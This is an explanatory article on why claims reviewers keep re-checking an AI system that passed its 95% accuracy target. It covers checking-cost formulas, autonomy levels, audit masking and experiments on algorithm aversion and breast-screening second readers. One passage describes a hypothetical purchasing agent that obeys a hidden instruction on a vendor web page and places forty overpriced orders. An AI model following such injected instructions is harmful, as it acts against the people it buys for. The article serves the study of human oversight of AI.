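# Trust gaps between review teams and AI systems that meet their accuracy targets

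## What a trust gap is, and the terms needed to describe one

A trust gap is the difference between how much the people who check an AI system's output rely on it and how much its measured performance would justify. The gap is easiest to see when a system has met its organisation's accuracy target but staff go on re-checking and reversing its output much as they did before. Sometimes they do this out of stubbornness, and sometimes because they know something that the target left out.

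The problem is older than current AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) collects examples of people relying on machines too little and too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation researchers call the first pattern disuse and the second misuse. Both terms describe failures, while "trust gap" is more neutral because people can have good reasons for holding back.

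### An invented insurer

In an invented case, an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and an AI system decides whether to pay each one and how much. The managers required 95% of its decisions to be correct before they would give it more freedom. Auditors reworked a sample of 1,000 decisions by hand and agreed with 970 of them, or 97%. The managers then told the claims staff that they now needed to handle only claims where the system gets stuck or the payment exceeds a set limit. Months later, the staff still reopen most of the system's decisions.

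At 97% accuracy, about 300 of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong. If the auditors drew the 1,000 claims at random, the system's true accuracy on claims of that kind is very probably between about 96% and 98%, a range entirely above the target.

The 95% is the insurer's **threshold**, the measured score, fixed in advance, at which an organisation says a system may have more independence. The managers chose it because they decided that 500 wrong decisions a month would be tolerable, and the insurer's complaints department might well have chosen a different number.

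Each member of the claims staff is a **reviewer**, a person whose job is to check, approve or correct an AI system's output. A group of reviewers is an **oversight team**. An **override** occurs when a reviewer replaces or reverses the system's decision. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

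Reopening a claim is different from overriding it. A clerk who reopens a claim, reviews it and leaves the system's decision in place has spent time on it without changing the outcome. An insurer that logged only overrides would miss most of the reviewing its staff do.

### Trust, reliance and the ways reliance goes wrong

**Trust** is an attitude towards a system, and **reliance** is the observable act of using its output. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People may also have to use a system they do not much trust.

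Perceived risk also affects whether a person who trusts a system relies on it. *Trust Us* proposes a model in which a person weighs trust against perceived risk, and the result is the intention to rely. A claims clerk could therefore believe the 97% figure completely and still reopen a large claim, because her name is on it. If the insurer surveyed its clerks and found that they trusted the system, it would not yet know whether they relied on it. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that researchers should measure reliance case by case, separately from trust.

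Reliance on an individual decision can fail in two ways. **Over-reliance** is accepting wrong output, and **under-reliance** is rejecting correct output. A clerk over-relies by approving one of the month's 300 bad decisions and under-relies by reversing one of the 9,700 good ones, and the same clerk can do both. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a more serious example of under-reliance, in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and so risks a preventable death. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, a clerk who approves every decision does badly, even though 97% of the decisions are right.

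These definitions do not cover a case that matters for the insurer. If its staff reopened all 10,000 claims, corrected the 300 wrong ones and left the rest alone, they would show neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. The trust gap would still be very large, because they would accept none of the system's decisions without checking. Whether that much checking is wasteful depends on what a check costs and what a missed error costs.

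A **seeded error** is a known mistake that an organisation places among real outputs to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Reviewers who miss seeded errors are over-relying on the AI system, however long they spend on each case.

A trust gap also differs from what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The insurer could have both, with too many clerks on routine windscreen claims and too few on the rare claims that the system handles badly.

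### Levels of autonomy

The managers' instruction to the claims staff changed the system's **level of autonomy**, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve, be told or step in. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and notes that the car industry has its own for driving automation. The framework adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That paper sorts systems by the role left to the user, and illustrates the roles by describing five ways the same system could handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the insurer.

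| Level and user's role | What the user does | What this would mean for a claims clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the system for parts of it | Decides each claim, and asks the system to summarise a document |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work with the system, edits its output freely and can take over at any point | Works on claims alongside the system and rewrites what looks wrong |
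| 3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences, and requests changes instead of making them | Answers the system's question about an ambiguous policy clause |
| 4. Approver | Steps in when the system is stuck or an action needs sign-off | Sees only blocked claims and payments over the limit |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the system off | Watches, with no say in any single claim |

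The names are easy to confuse because Feng and colleagues name the person's role, while other scales name the machine's. In their scale, the consultant is the person, and the system leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale in which "AI as a consultant" means a system that acts only when a person calls on it.

The insurer's staff are officially approvers, but they act as collaborators, opening, editing and taking over decisions that nobody sent them. They have not fully returned to being operators, because the system still processes every claim without waiting for a clerk to ask. The fit with level 2 is a little loose, because Feng and colleagues describe a user and a system that divide the work by design, whereas the insurer's clerks took on the role without any manager choosing it.

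Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-bounded tasks. They also propose a test in which evaluators first run the system without help, then add human involvement only until it reaches the required score. A system that needs no help counts as level 5. If the insurer's system reached its 97% without help, it would count as level 5 on that test, but its managers have granted it level 4 and its reviewers treat it as level 2. Managers can reasonably grant less autonomy than the test would allow, but the difference between the level they granted and the level reviewers use needs explaining.

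Clerks who keep opening files may be doing some good, since they are at least reading them. The known weakness of the approver's role is that people stop paying attention and approve whatever comes, and Feng and colleagues list this among the role's unsolved problems.

The managers could end the slide tomorrow by disabling the button that reopens a claim. The records would then list the staff as approvers, but the managers would have learned nothing about whether the staff agreed with that role. Reviewers have **internalised** a level of autonomy when they work to it because they accept the reasons for it, and not only because someone told them to. Weiner (2009), in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*, similarly distinguishes people who commit to a change because they want to, have to, or feel they ought to. He considers commitment strongest when people want the change. Where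 commitment and confidence are low, he expects grudging compliance at best, with patchy use.

### Capability, readiness and impact

The insurer's 97% figure measures **technical capability**, which is what the system achieves under test conditions. **Organisational readiness** is whether staff, rules, authority and working methods allow the system to be used at a given level of autonomy. **Realised impact** is the measured change in time, cost, quality or harm once the system is in use. An organisation can have a capable system without being ready to use it, and can be ready to use it without realising any impact.

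Microsoft's cloud network operations group had a capable AI system before it was ready to let the system act alone. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how the system recommended repairs, which engineers then approved. The recommendations were 94% accurate, but getting permission for the system to act alone took extensive demonstration, a gradual widening of its authority and a detailed safety analysis. The move from recommending to acting took five months. An organization can also lack readiness for reasons unrelated to trust. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that General Motors used design software to produce a seat bracket 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the old one, but never put it into production because its suppliers worked in stamped steel and could not make the shape.

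Staff can be ready for an AI system that still has no impact. Suppose the insurer's staff accept the approver's role and stop reopening claims, but the finance department still sends out payments once a fortnight. Customers wait as long as before, and the hours saved in the claims office go to other meetings. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, divides the process from choosing a model to realising value into six stages and points out that a project that completes five and stalls at the last has earned nothing. Costa works for an IT services company and labels his failure rates for each stage as illustrative, so the stages are more useful than the numbers. Weiner argues that a badly designed change of any kind brings no benefit, however willingly people carry it out. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, also cautions against blaming the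 AI for a shortfall that the organisation may have caused.

### Three explanations for the insurer's gap

There are three possible explanations for why competent people keep reopening decisions that are 97% correct. Different explanations may apply to different clerks, but each leads to a different remedy and would leave different traces in the insurer's records.

**Reviewers misjudge the system.** The clerks may think the system is worse than it is, or think they are better than they are. Raees and Papangelis mention both, along with algorithm aversion, the tendency to treat a system's advice as inferior because a machine produced it. Malik adds that people may fixate on the worst thing an AI system could do and neglect what it does on average. If the clerks are misjudging the system, they should estimate its accuracy at well below 97%, and their overrides should make decisions worse on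 balance. Better evidence about the system's record should then shrink the gap.

**The metric leaves out what reviewers answer for.** The audit gave a wrongly refused payment for a burnt-down house the same weight as a small overpayment on a lost suitcase, and it did not score whether an explanation would satisfy a customer or a regulator. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence and found that organisations establish trust in four ways: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. A test score belongs only to the statistical way. One interviewee, who designs driver-assistance software, works to a failure rate of one in a hundred million per hour, which no audit of 1,000 cases could confirm. Their untested hypothesis is that a mismatch between an AI system's authority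 and the organisation around it produces either danger or needless friction. The insurer's managers see friction. If the metric is the problem, the clerks' overrides should improve something the audit never scored, and a higher score on the same audit would not change the clerks' minds.

**The organisation gives reviewers reasons to keep checking.** In this case the clerks judge the system correctly and the audit measured the right thing, but relying on the system is against the clerks' own interests. Malik reports that organisations treat human errors as occasions for learning and AI errors as system failures. A clerk who expects an inquiry over any bad decision she lets through, and no credit for the hours she saves, will keep opening files even though she would put the system's accuracy at about 97% if asked. More audits would not change her habits, but a written rule on who is responsible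 for an unreviewed claim might change them within a week.

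## When it is rational to keep checking a system that has passed

Even if the insurer's clerks believed the 97% figure and had no fear of blame, they could still be right to reopen claims. Whether they are depends on what a check costs and how much it saves, and the managers considered neither when they set the 95% threshold.

### The checking rule

Suppose the system gets a decision wrong with probability p. If a decision is wrong, a clerk who checks it finds the error with probability d. An error that nobody finds costs the insurer L, and each check costs c. A check then saves p × d × L on average, so checking pays when

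p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L). Checks save money only when the error rate is higher than that.

Suppose that a check costs the insurer €6 of a clerk's time, that clerks find 70% of errors, and that a missed error costs €400. Checking pays for itself if the system's error rate is above 6 / (0.7 × 400), or 2.14%. The system's error rate is 3%, so an average check prevents €8.40 in losses. If the clerks check all 10,000 claims in a month, they spend €60,000 of their time and prevent 210 errors worth €84,000. Checking therefore saves the insurer €24,000 a month, even though the system has passed its threshold.

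On these figures, a €6 check is worth its cost unless accuracy is above 97.86%. If the system barely met its 95% target, each check would save an average of €14. The audit leaves some doubt about whether checking is worthwhile, because the true error rate could be as low as about 2%, and a check would then save only €5.60.

If every claim looks alike, each check has the same expected return, so the insurer should check either all of them or none. Factories have long applied the same reasoning to incoming parts. A more realistic model lets the checker decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assumes that the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent, quickly at first and then slowly. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to undo if it escapes. Checking is worth the time when the error rate is above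 about 0.85%. Above that rate, the ideal checker spends less time as the system improves, and the share of work that goes out with an error stays at about 0.85%. That share falls only once the system's own error rate drops below this level and checking stops.

Lijo also calculates how much time people lose by misjudging the system. When the system is often wrong, a person who underestimates its error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes a draft, and a person who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses 7. Lijo concludes that if people must misjudge the system, they should do so "in the paranoid direction". That advice does not carry over to a fairly good system like the insurer's, where too much caution can waste as much time as too little. With a 3% error rate and the same assumptions about time, a person who trusts the system too much and skips the check loses about 6.4 minutes a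 draft, and a person who thinks it is wrong 30% of the time loses about 7.

### The cost of reversing correct decisions

So far the rule assumes that clerks do no harm when the system is right. In practice a clerk who opens a correct decision may reverse it. Let f be the share of correct decisions that a checking clerk wrongly reverses, and K the cost of each such reversal. Checking now pays when

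p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

If wrongly reversing a correct decision also costs €400, 60 wrong reversals a month, or about one in every 160 correct decisions, use up the €24,000 gain. If reviewers wrongly reverse 0.5% of correct decisions, the break-even error rate rises from 2.14% to 2.84%, and a system with 3% errors is only just worth checking. If they wrongly reverse 1%, each check costs €9.88, including the expected cost of wrong reversals, and saves €8.40.

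Managers who count only the errors their clerks catch will therefore overrate the clerks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the losses that remain after human review in its cost model and lists the rate of false corrections among the things an organisation should measure, but it is a theoretical paper and measures none of them. To estimate f, the insurer could ask its auditors to rework a random sample of the claims that clerks reversed, then compare the number of bad reversals with the number of correct decisions the clerks had opened.

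Whether a second look helps also depends on what the reviewer knows that the system does not. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who correctly combines the system's output with their own knowledge always improves the decision, however capable the system becomes. But a sufficiently capable system does better alone than with a person who counts shared information twice. A clerk would make this mistake if she read the same repair estimate as the system, reached the same figure, and treated the match as independent confirmation. The model covers accuracy but not the cost of the clerk's time, so even a clerk who never makes the mistake may cost more than she saves.

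### Errors cluster, so the average settles no single case

An error rate of 3% does not mean that each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong. Suppose that 7,000 of the insurer's monthly claims are routine, such as windscreens and lost luggage, and the system gets 70 of them wrong. It gets 230 of the other 3,000 wrong. The average is still 3%, but the error rate is 1% in one group and 7.7% in the other, on either side of the 2.14% break-even. Leaving wrong reversals aside, the monthly costs are:

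| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | €0 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Check everything | €60,000 | €36,000 | €96,000 |
| Check only the 3,000 riskier claims | €18,000 | €55,600 | €73,600 |

Clerks who reopen every claim are right to check the riskier ones, but they waste €22,400 a month on the routine ones and should stop checking those. A manager who told them to stop checking altogether would do more damage than they do now by checking everything.

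An AI system's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. The models made no errors when copying fixed fields out of fund documents, but they were right only 79.9% of the time when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. One model scored only 31.9% on reconciliation, yet its overall score of 92.7% would have met a 90% target for average accuracy.

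To skip some checks safely, a reviewer needs a way to tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong. Claim type can help, and so can the system's stated confidence if it tracks accuracy. Ahuja estimated that reviewers would have to check all the output of a plain tool that stated no confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work in a second pass cut the share to 44%, but this took more than twice as long as the plain tool and stayed within the tolerance in only 16 set-ups. Most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so Ahuja expects worse results on real work.

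High confidence alone is a poor reason to stop checking. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts judged a sample of the answers that passed, and a statistical test approved only the cut-off scores for which those judgments supported an error rate below 5%. As the experts judged more answers, the share the system could release without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with about 1.20% of the released answers wrong. That still left experts with about three-quarters of the questions. Simpler rules that released any answer with consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.30% of answers.

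Agreement between several AI systems can mislead in the same way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI workers vote on each answer and sometimes all fail for a shared reason. In the harsher version, the majority was wrong in 11.75% of all cases but in 24.28% of the unanimous ones. A reviewer who accepted unanimous answers without checking them would have skipped the riskiest group. The simulation also included a checker that always failed in the same cases as the workers. In the milder version, 11.80% of answers were wrong after that checker reviewed every case, compared with 11.57% with no checking. For the insurer, a second AI system that resembles the first may be a bad substitute for a clerk.

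### What a clean sample does not rule out

Some errors are so costly that the insurer would want almost none of them. Suppose the auditors found no serious errors, such as a wrongly refused payment for a burnt-down house, in their 1,000 claims. If the true rate of serious errors were r, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 random claims would be (1 − r) to the power of 1,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the **rule of three**: after n cases with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The audit therefore cannot rule out up to about 30 serious errors a month, though the true number may well be zero.

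If a serious error costs €20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the break-even rate for serious errors is 6 / (0.7 × 20,000), or 0.043%. Lijo uses the rule of three in reverse to find how many cases without a serious error would justify an end to checking, which is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate. The insurer would need about 7,000 claims in a row with no serious error, seven times the size of its audit. A driver-assistance designer interviewed by Bosch and colleagues works to a standard of one failure per hundred million hours, which by the same rule would require 300 million hours without a failure.

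A less demanding target needs less evidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which sets out a plan for testing AI agents that operate computer networks, estimates that a claim of less than 1% damage needs a few hundred clean runs in each test condition. Each failure raises the number of runs needed. In *CORE-RL* (2026), an evaluation of AI control software, showing at 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two.

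The rule of three also holds only if next month's claims resemble the ones in the sample. After a flood, the system could receive claims unlike any it has handled and make errors of a kind that no auditor has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which testers keep a running upper limit on the chance that the next case will produce a new kind of failure and stop once it falls below a level they chose beforehand. In its simplest form, the method still needs test cases from one unchanging mix, so it would fail after a flood too.

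An audit of finished claims can also mislead if clerks have already corrected some of the errors. Suppose that clerks had checked every claim and fixed 70% of the errors before the auditors arrived. The 3% error rate that the auditors found would then mean that the system's own error rate was 10%. If managers removed the clerks because of that audit, the number of bad decisions would more than triple. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time but appears to be right 90% of the time because a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. Azevedo argues that organisations should decide how much authority to give a system based only on its uncorrected output. Clerks who have spent months fixing the system's mistakes may know its uncorrected error rate better than their managers do.

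### Why benchmark averages and daily experience diverge

A test can also misstate a system's accuracy because its mix of questions differs from the mix in the actual work. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that this mismatch tends to make users encounter a system's weak spots more often than its benchmark average implies.

Gans compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are known points, and the planks between them sag more when the gap is longer. Suppose half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

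In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The system answers correctly at randomly scattered points and estimates between them, with an expected error that grows with the length of the gap. A benchmark with one question per gap weights short and long gaps equally. A user whose tasks fall anywhere on the line lands in long gaps more often, so the user's expected error is twice the benchmark's. The factor of two depends on the random scatter. In general, the factor is one plus the square of the gaps' relative spread (their standard deviation divided by their mean), so the two errors would be equal if the points were evenly spaced.

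The discrepancy persists as the system improves. If the builders double the number of pylons, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still across the long ones. Gans also shows that adding knowledge in a well-covered area raises a provider's benchmark score as much as adding it in a bad gap, while users gain most when the provider splits the longest gap. A system's score could therefore rise for some time while its reviewers see much the same failures.

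The argument does not apply to every test. The insurer's auditors drew their 1,000 claims at random from real ones, which gives each type of claim its proper weight, but a test pack from the system's vendor might weight them differently. If 90% of the claims in the pack were routine, the system's error rate on it would be about 1.7%, below the 2.14% break-even rate, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that it could stop checking. Gans's theorem also assumes a simplified world in which errors vary smoothly along a line, and it does not measure how far off any actual benchmark is.

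Reviewers' experience can also be unrepresentative. A clerk who sees only the 3,000 riskier claims finds that the system gets about one in 13 wrong, while across all claims it gets one in 33 wrong. Her estimate is right for the claims she sees, but if she assumes that windscreen claims are just as bad, she will want to check work that does not need it. Reporting error rates by claim type would help her and her managers more than either average.

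In Gans's model, someone who can see how reliable a system is on each task gains from even a weak system, because they can use it only where it is good. If they must instead use it for everything or nothing, they should reject it when its average error is too high for the stakes.

### A formula for the best level of autonomy

The checking rule treats errors as separate events, but one error can lead to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page with a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews its work, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order.

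Their model looks for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, which they call a. Reviewing one action costs c_r. An unreviewed action causes expected harm h, and this harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from actions that nobody reviewed. Raising a slightly saves c_r and adds h + 2βha of harm. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

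a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

If h is greater than c_r, the formula gives a negative number and it is best to review everything. If the formula gives a number above 1, it is best to review nothing.

Darapaneni and colleagues work three examples with β = 1.5. When harm is 0.8 of the review cost, a* is 0.2 / 2.4, or 0.08, so people should review almost everything. When harm exceeds the review cost, a* is 0. For a low-stakes agent, they describe the harm as a third of the review cost and report an a* of 0.78, but a third gives 0.67, and 0.78 fits a ratio of 0.3. They also write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when harm is below the review cost. This is too strong, because with β = 1.5 full autonomy is best when harm is a quarter of the review cost or less.

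For the insurer, checking a routine claim costs €6 and prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × €400, or €2.80, of harm. With β = 0, the formula gives the same result as the checking rule, and the clerks should leave all routine claims alone. With β = 1.5, a* is 0.38, and they should still review 62% of them. The answer depends heavily on β, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has yet estimated β for a real deployment. A wrong payment for one suitcase probably does not cause another, so the insurer's β may be near zero. It would be much higher if the system learned from its own past decisions, or if fraudsters found a mistake they could repeat.

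An organisation may also be unable to review the ideal share of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues write that the law may require human review of some actions whatever the cost, such as decisions with legal effect on a person, and that staff time limits how much can be reviewed. They recommend setting autonomy separately for each class of action.

### What these models leave out

All of these calculations need numbers that most organisations do not have. The insurer measured p, but it would have to plant errors to learn d, and its estimate of L would be partly a guess. If clerks find only half of the errors, the break-even rate rises to 3% and checking everything is no longer justified. The value of d is also unlikely to stay fixed, because clerks who see very few errors may look less carefully. The controlled experiments on reviewers are relevant to how much this happens.

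Checks also produce information, which the rule leaves out. If clerks stop opening routine claims, nobody will notice when the error rate on them rises from 1% to 4%. In Azevedo's model, evidence about a system becomes less relevant as conditions change, so confidence in the system falls back unless new observations replace the old ones. It makes sense for the insurer to keep checking a small random sample of routine claims, even though each check loses money by itself.

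Finally, the rule uses the insurer's costs, but the clerk decides whether to open the file. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check based on their own gains and losses. In this model, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from doing the work by hand to handing all of it to the AI. Two clerks of nearly equal skill could therefore rationally make opposite choices.

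Huang and colleagues focus on workers who check too little because a failure costs them less than it costs their employer. The insurer's clerks may have the opposite problem. If a clerk would pay €1,000 to avoid the inquiry that follows a missed error, her break-even rate is 0.86%, so she will keep checking a system with a 1% error rate. If she is paid by the hour and nobody minds how long she takes, a check costs her almost nothing, and no realistic improvement in the system would give her a reason to stop.

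## Controlled experiments on how reviewers treat accurate systems

The share of errors that reviewers find and the share of correct decisions they wrongly reverse both vary, although the checking rule assumes they are fixed. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are correct and can vary one condition at a time, such as whether people have just seen the system fail.

### Algorithm aversion

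*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well past MBA students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts, but first had to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own but in one experiment a stranger's.

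In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly split people into groups before this choice. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, one made its own forecasts and saw the true results, one did both, and one did neither. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% more on the airline task.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's and a person's forecasts, and the 610 who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person make bigger mistakes than the model did not consistently lower confidence in the person.

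This loss of confidence was partly reasonable. People who had seen no forecasts knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model, while those who watched it learned that it missed by about 23 percentiles on average. But they misjudged how it compared with their own forecasts, which missed by about 27. The experiments also differ from the insurer's case, because a model that is visibly off on most forecasts makes a different impression from a system that is right 97 times in 100. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would win people over.

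Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Claims clerks are in that position, but the suggestion is tentative because the comparison runs across two experiments.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up study, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. The researchers told participants that a model for forecasting school test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a later experiment,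 smaller limits made little difference: 71% chose the model when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could adjust nothing.

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5, so people were probably not choosing the model because they could now fix its errors. Having some control over the forecasts seems to have been enough for them to choose it. The kind of control affected accuracy, though. On the airline task, people who could change 10 forecasts by any amount did no better than people who could change none, because many of them made large changes that were wrong.

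The insurer could try something similar by letting clerks change a payment by up to 2% without reopening the claim. This might well reduce reopening, but presumably just as much among clerks whose caution was justified, because the experiments gave people a reason to use the model and no new way to tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

### Later studies found less aversion, and sometimes the reverse

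Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and colleagues note that some influential evidence for algorithm aversion comes from people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, tries to reconcile the two findings. It covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and do not think the task calls for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer a person. A clerk might therefore be content to let the system settle windscreen claims but want a colleague to handle a claim for a burnt-down house, even if the system were equally accurate on both.

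Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, the average opinion of AI would sit at about the 42nd percentile of opinions of the alternative. They also argue that the resistance changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their participants were consumers choosing a service, who do not have to answer for its mistakes. Even so, the findings are weak support for a manager who attributes the claims staff's behaviour to a general dislike of machines.

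### Radiologists who read after an AI

An experiment on breast screening is closer to a reviewer's work. In routine screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the effect of having an AI do the first reading. The team, which included staff of the company that makes the AI, collected mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and the AI each marked suspicious areas on every mammogram.

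Four other radiologists acted as second readers. Each reviewed all 220 cases with the first reader's marks shown, and could confirm or dismiss those marks or add new ones. The second reader's decision was final. For each second reader and case, a computer program randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether to tell the second reader the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes so that their appearance would not reveal the source. The second readers knew the AI's test results and common failures, but got no feedback on their own performance during the experiment.

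Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader clears. Sossavi and colleagues set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and it did, at 83.6% against their 84.3%. The AI's specificity was 71.5%, against the radiologists' 84.5%, so it raised a false alarm on about 28 of every 100 healthy breasts, compared with about 16 for the radiologists.

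This AI would have met a hospital target of finding as many cancers as a radiologist does, but its reviewers would still have had good reason to doubt its alarms. Some of the extra scrutiny it received was therefore justified.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
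| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own scores, but the results section shows that they are the scores for the final decisions, made after a second reader's input. Overall, 80.8% of final decisions were correct when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they caught far fewer missed cancers when the first reader was an AI than when it was a colleague.

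To separate the quality of the first reading from the way people treated it, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reading was equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of a correct decision to 67%. The advantage came mainly from people rejecting the AI's false alarms.

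Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists look harder at an AI's opinion. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A radiologist may recognise a harmless deposit whether a person or an AI flagged it.

The random disclosure of the first reader's identity is better evidence that the source itself matters. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 13.6% of cases when they did not know who the first reader was, and in 19.1% when they did. The abstract attributes the rise to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the results section attributes it to knowing the first reader's identity, whether or not it was an AI.

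The scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss cancers that the AI had correctly marked. This happened in 13 readings, and never with a radiologist's mark. The tumours were mostly small or faint, with a median size of 11 mm. Seven of the dismissals occurred when the second reader knew the mark came from the AI and six when the source was hidden, so prejudice against the AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the number of false alarms may have overloaded the readers. A reviewer who has just dismissed several false alarms may be quicker to dismiss a correct mark.

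The study can also be used to estimate d and f, the two shares in the checking rule. Across all 1,760 readings, with each breast counted separately, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 correct ones (about 5%). These rates are approximate because the paper's other totals do not match these counts exactly.

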